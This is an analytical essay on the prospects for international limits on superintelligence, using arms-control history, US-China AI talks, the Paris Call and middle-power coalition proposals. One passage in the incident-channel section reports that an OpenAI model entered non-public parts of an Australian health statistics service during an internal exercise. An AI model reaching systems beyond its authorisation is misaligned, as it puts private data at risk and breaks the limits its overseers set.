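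The United States and Iran still had no nuclear agreement in early December. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need one. The next day, an IAEA report described regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran is thought to keep its most highly enriched uranium. Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) calls the situation a "frozen war", with each side blockading the other around the Strait.

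Iran refuses to discuss new inspections while the American president threatens to attack, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran says it is committed to full monitoring once conditions allow. Iran's nuclear chief says Iranian experts can rebuild the damaged sites, according to the Iranian state outlet PressTV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

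The attacks clearly delayed Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but it is less clear whether they made Iran more determined to build a bomb. Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) describes Iran as facing a decision about whether to stay in the NPT. Iran has not left, and no public evidence shows that it has decided to build a weapon. Inspectors have clearly lost information. They could measure Iran's stock of enriched uranium before June 2025, and now they cannot confirm where all of it is.

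Hendrycks and Khoja compare Mutual Assured AI Malfunction with the effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. If the comparison holds, strikes on data centres might delay a project by destroying chips, but the model weights could survive, as Iran's uranium did, and weights are far easier to copy and hide. Iran also has little assurance that cooperating would keep it safe, because one bombing campaign began on the day of a planned inspection and another during talks.

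### Have great powers ever restricted a weapon with no substitute?

Emery‑Xu and colleagues say there is no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The claim is narrow, since a counter-example must meet all of these conditions. The Biological Weapons Convention had no verification, and nuclear weapons were a substitute for biological ones. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, but ground-based missiles could do the same job, and the treaty restricted deployment rather than development.

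The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better candidate, because the great powers accepted inspections and destroyed stocks they held. But chemical weapons do little against troops with protective equipment, and the great powers had other ways to destroy any target. The convention still shows that great powers will admit inspectors to sensitive sites when they no longer much want the weapon.

The ABM Treaty is a partial counter-example, because it restricted development but ended when one side wanted the technology more. It banned the development and testing of missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. That goes further than the description by Emery‑Xu and colleagues, who call it a limit on deploying defences that would not have worked well anyway. Nothing else could shoot down a missile, although each side could rely on the threat of retaliation instead. The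 treaty lasted 30 years, during which neither side could be sure that missile defence would never work. The Soviet Union built one illegal radar, which it later admitted.

The best counter-example may be the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited battleships, which most admirals thought would decide the next naval war and which no other ship could then replace. They scrapped ships, including some still under construction, and capped the size of new ones and their guns. But the five kept large fleets and moved some of their rivalry into cruisers. The treaty also had no inspectors, because battleships were hard to hide. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

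The claim therefore holds in its strict form, but great powers have restricted weapons they value when each side could count the other's weapons from outside and keep enough of its own to feel safe. A cap on AI might meet these conditions if it allowed each side a similar amount of visible compute. A complete ban on superintelligence would be much closer to the case for which Emery‑Xu and colleagues find no precedent.

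Biological weapons are the closest parallel to the danger a misaligned superintelligence would pose to its owner, because they could also harm the side that used them. That risk was one reason to give them up, but it did not persuade the Soviet Union to do so.

### What explains success?

Acting early does not guarantee success. In 1899 several great powers agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, before anyone had a useful bomber. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, aircraft looked more promising and many refused. The Baruch Plan also came early and failed, while the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention came late but have lasted.

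Acting early makes control simpler, as it would have in 1946, but it also has a risk. Emery‑Xu and colleagues describe the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments that regulate early may not yet know which risks to control, while those that wait may find that the technology has spread too far. The Montreal Protocol was well timed because scientists could already measure the damage and most of it was still avoidable.

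Substitutes help explain the ozone, biological and chemical agreements. They may also explain some of the NPT's success, if an ally's nuclear protection counts as a substitute for having a bomb. The naval and US-Soviet treaties were easier to negotiate because they had few participants, but the 1946 negotiations also had only two main parties and failed. Pressure from great powers explains much of the NPT's record among smaller states, but not why a great power would restrict itself, since no stronger party exists to pressure it.

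These explanations overlap, and there are too few cases to separate them. The Montreal Protocol, for example, had good timing, substitutes for the chemicals it restricted, few producers and American support, so nobody can tell which of these were necessary for its success.

The cases are also a biased sample, because people remember signed agreements and publicized attacks more readily than talks that never began or weapons that states quietly dropped. South Africa, for example, built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it told the world in 1993. Even conclusions about air strikes depend on the example. The bombing of Osirak suggests that an attack strengthens a state's resolve, but Israel also destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria does not seem to have tried again.

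## Would the United States and China agree, and would others comply?

Most arms treaties that lasted either restricted weapons their members could do without or left each side with enough weapons to feel safe. An agreement on superintelligence would require more of its members, so its prospects depend heavily on whether the United States and China want limits at all. By December 2026 they had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had not agreed to limit AI development.

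### The dialogue and the incident channel

President Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and the two governments published separate accounts of the results. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) calls these the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", and puts the next exchange in November.

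Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese text never uses the term. So despite its American name, the dialogue covers AI in general, and neither government's passage on it mentions preventing or delaying systems far better than humans.

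The AI agreement is seventh of eight items on the Chinese list, which also states that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail about the American plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*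 (2026) notes that the plans included no commitment to slow AI development. China's public summary mentions neither testing nor human judgment.

Nobody has said publicly what counts as a serious incident, who will staff the channel or what either government must do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In June 2026, for example, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that patient records had been accessed. It is unclear whether the United States would have to tell China about a case like this. If the model had entered a Chinese hospital's network instead, Beijing might have mistaken it for American espionage, and a quick warning could have helped.

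A warning helps only if the other side answers and believes it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government might also doubt a warning, because the other side could launch a cyberattack and blame a runaway AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. These might build some trust, but they would not help either side find a secret project, since each government would choose what to report.

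### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first "any military decisions" and then "major military actions". The second phrase is much narrower, since a drone's choice of target is a military decision but perhaps not a major action. "Involved" is also ambiguous, and could mean that an officer approves each strike or only that an officer switched the system on.

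Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's description is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding extends this to conventional war. Rendall and colleagues describe the danger that a state falling behind lets machines decide when to launch. The understanding would reduce that danger, but neither side can check how the other's command systems work, and both remain free to build superintelligence.

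In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the two leaders met, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad. Bessent saw no conflict, because the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". A government can indeed keep officers in charge of its weapons and still try to build the best AI. The understanding is therefore weak evidence that either government would accept a limit on development, which would directly affect the competition.

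### Does either government want limits?

The American government has mostly spoken against strict limits on AI. In June Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for the United States in AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump later softened his tone, saying in early November that he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on the day of the Shenzhen meeting he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

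Chinese leaders sound more favourable, though they have promised little. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports Xi's view that AI must develop under human control. His foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two presidents had agreed to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI together (Guangming Online, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). A few days later, a spokesperson said China was willing to continue the dialogue (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). But a government can police how people use AI while its companies go on building more capable systems as fast as they can.

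Both governments suspected that Amodei's September call for a slowdown was meant to help the other country. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a conspiracy to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. A proposal for limits may therefore have a better chance if it does not come from either country's leading companies.

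People who think China is racing to superintelligence often point to Chinese companies' spending. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation, replied by citing Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

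This shows that a large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but it reveals less about the government's aims. Alibaba had announced the $53 billion in February 2025, for three years of spending on cloud computing and AI infrastructure in general. Amazon alone made more than twice that amount in capital investments in 2025. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI, not for reaching superintelligence. This fits Rendall and colleagues' view that China does not yet appear determined to race, though the same companies and data centres would be available if the government decided to do so.

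A government's actions are limited evidence of whether it would agree to a pause, because a state that races only for fear of its rival behaves much like one that wants to dominate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to question the assumption that a pause must go against a state's interests. If that assumption is wrong, a government could be racing now and still prefer that both stop. A conditional offer would be better evidence of this preference than spending. For instance, either government could offer to forbid training runs above a certain size if the other did the same and let inspectors check. The September texts contain no such offer.

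For now, both governments appear to want to avoid accidents and misunderstandings, but neither appears to be seeking limits on development. Trump's opposition to limits is clearer than Xi's, partly because Trump talks about it more. Both governments changed their official language within weeks in the autumn of 2026, so a serious incident could change it again.

### Who has promised what

Other governments have begun to act without waiting for the United States and China. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. Neither the United States nor China signed, but some of the leading American developers did,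 including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and Meta did not sign, and the words "where appropriate" leave each company a good deal of choice over outside testing.

Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which his office describes in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will promote the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies.

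| Arrangement | Who has agreed to it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel | The United States and China | Talks about AI, and a way to report incidents |
| Shenzhen understanding | Trump and Xi, by Bessent's account | Human involvement in major military decisions |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate", and shared alerts |
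| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Human control, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, beneficial use |
| UN framework | Nobody yet | Management of AI risks, with independent oversight |

None of these arrangements limits how capable an AI system may become. The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China both belong to the G20, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. The UN Security Council can impose obligations on every country, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

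### Could middle powers press the superpowers?

Most countries have no company capable of building superintelligence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation affects how companies deploy their models. If one superpower gains a decisive lead, the middle powers can only hope that it respects their independence.

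In 2025 Alex Amadori and co-authors at two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, proposed that middle powers combine to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The coalition would form without either superpower and press both to join:

1. Members accept inspection and limits on AI research, much like those in the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues.
2. They stop selling AI hardware and software to outsiders, and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services.
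3. They publish red lines for AI research. When an outsider crosses one, all members respond together, starting with tighter export controls and ending with complete economic isolation.
4. In extreme cases they treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. On 2025 figures, the European Union and India together would narrowly pass both thresholds. Doing so without India would be much harder, because the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have about 30 per cent of world output but only 9 per cent of the population. They would need several countries the size of Indonesia or Nigeria to join.

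The members would join by consent, but the plan would coerce the world's two strongest states. Some middle powers could exert pressure, since the most advanced chips depend on Dutch and Japanese machines and South Korean memory. But the superpowers could keep using their existing chips for years. The United States could also retaliate, because the Dutch machines contain American technology and many of the likely members rely on American military protection.

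Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the paper "admirably honest" about what its strategy would require, but thinks governments could not be persuaded to adopt the strategy. He sees no way a US government would let other countries dictate its AI policy. He also objects that the plan offers no way to back down and that each member would gain a lot by leaving.

Suppose 20 countries join, each values stopping superintelligence at 100 points, and each member raises the chance of success by two percentage points. Together they have a 40 per cent chance of success, worth 40 points to each. A member that leaves lowers the chance by two percentage points, so it loses two points of value. If Washington offers each member cheap access to American AI worth five points, each does better by leaving. A penalty of more than three points for leaving would hold the coalition together,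 but the countries that had to impose it would be receiving similar offers.

Timing is also a problem, as Amadori and co-authors acknowledge. Suppose a superpower sees an even chance of winning a prize worth 100 points, and loses eight points for each year of isolation. Its expected gain from continuing is 50 points, so it will accept just over six years of isolation. Economic pressure might therefore work if superintelligence is 15 years away, but not if it is three years away. In the second case, the coalition's only remaining option would be force against states with nuclear weapons.

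Amadori and co-authors hope that once the coalition is large enough, each superpower will see that it could isolate the other by joining. The superpower that is behind in the race has more reason to join, because it would be giving up a race it expected to lose. If China joined the EU and India, the coalition would have nearly 40 per cent of world output. But few European governments would want to work with China against the United States while depending on American protection.

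Middle powers also have less confrontational strategies. Chatham House, a British research institute, describes a scenario in which they commit to one superpower in return for guaranteed access to AI and security. Forethought recommends that they keep some bargaining power, for example by building factories and robots that AI will need, and then try to ensure that any superintelligence refuses to crush them. Leicht wants safety campaigners to help middle powers prepare for AI's effects at home, such as crime and lost jobs, instead of trying to control American and Chinese laboratories. He accepts that countries important to the chip supply chain have real influence, but thinks they would ruin their own economies by using it to halt AI.

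Middle powers would probably have more influence over an agreement that the superpowers already wanted. Inspectors could not track new chips without help from the countries that make chips and chipmaking machinery. A neutral country could also host the data centre where both sides check each other's computations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* anticipates that states with particular influence over AI development may join the United States and China on its governing council.

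### Pressure on states that stay outside

If the United States and China agreed on limits, they would still need other countries to comply. The simplest method is to offer members access to AI, monitored computing power or a share of the wealth, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear technology. This may be enough for a country that wants medicines and growth, but not for one that wants military power or fears its neighbours.

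Refusing to sell chips to a country outside the treaty works while that country cannot make its own, provided that members prevent smuggling and do not compete for the sales. Wider sanctions can hurt a country that already has chips. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty also lists restrictions on assets. Russia has long experience of living under sanctions, and its large nuclear arsenal would make it the most dangerous target for the sabotage and strikes that the draft allows as a last resort. A small country without nuclear weapons would be easier to coerce but less likely to build superintelligence.

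*Coercive Cooperation*, by the researcher Eric Drexler, offers a theory of when such pressure is justified. Drexler argues that advanced AI could make defence so effective that great powers would no longer need to dominate each other, but that governments do not consider this possible. Pressure would move them towards an outcome that benefits them too. In his illustration, each side gets 95 points if both cooperate. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek it, either could win or lose 100.

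The numbers show how hard this would be. If the last case is treated as an even gamble worth zero, each side does better by seeking domination whatever the other does, though only by five points if the other cooperates. If outside pressure takes 10 points from any state that seeks domination, cooperating becomes the better choice, but only for a state at least 95 per cent sure that its rival will cooperate too. With a penalty of 50 points, the state need only be 53 per cent sure. Mild pressure is therefore enough only when good inspection has already removed most of each side's doubt about the other.

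Drexler, following the economist Thomas Schelling, prefers warnings to threats. A state gives a warning when it says what it would do anyway in its own interest, and makes a threat when it promises a punishment that would also hurt itself, which the other side may therefore not believe. A chip supplier that refuses to equip a project it considers dangerous to itself can present the refusal as a warning, while an air strike on a nuclear power's data centre is much closer to a threat. Drexler adds that a state may be revealing hostile intent if it understands that mutual security is possible and still refuses it. That inference is risky, because the state may only distrust the people offering the deal.

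### When does pressure make states build alone?

China's nuclear programme shows why it is risky to rely on withholding technology. Mao decided to build a bomb in 1955, after American nuclear threats during the Korean War and over Taiwan. The Soviet Union helped at first, but in June 1959 it refused to supply a model of a bomb, and the next year it withdrew its experts. China continued alone, giving the project the code number 596 after the year and month of the Soviet refusal, and tested its first device in 1964. The space programme is a milder example. In 2011 the US Congress barred NASA from most cooperation with China, and ten years later China began to assemble its own space station.

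Pressure worked better on South Korea and Taiwan than on China, because they could keep American protection by giving up their secret nuclear weapons work. China in 1959 had no such protection to lose, and nobody was offering it a substitute for the bomb.

Libya's experience suggests that the target must also believe complying will make it safe. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003, after years of sanctions and secret talks with Britain and the United States. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons.

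Suppose a state outside an agreement would gain 20 points from joining and 60 from building superintelligence, which it has an even chance of doing, and that sanctions would take away 30 while it tries. If joining ends the sanctions, the state does better to join, because building has an expected value of zero. If it expects the sanctions to continue after it joins, joining is worth minus 10 and it will keep building. Equally severe sanctions therefore persuade the state to join only if it expects joining to end them.

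Pressure is therefore most likely to bring a state into an agreement if that state depends on the countries applying it, cannot replace what they withhold in time, and trusts them to stop once it complies. China is building its own chip industry, so it meets the second condition only partly and for a limited time, and there is little sign that it has the trust the third requires. The United States has not offered to lift its chip controls in return for limits on Chinese AI, so China cannot end them by accepting such limits.
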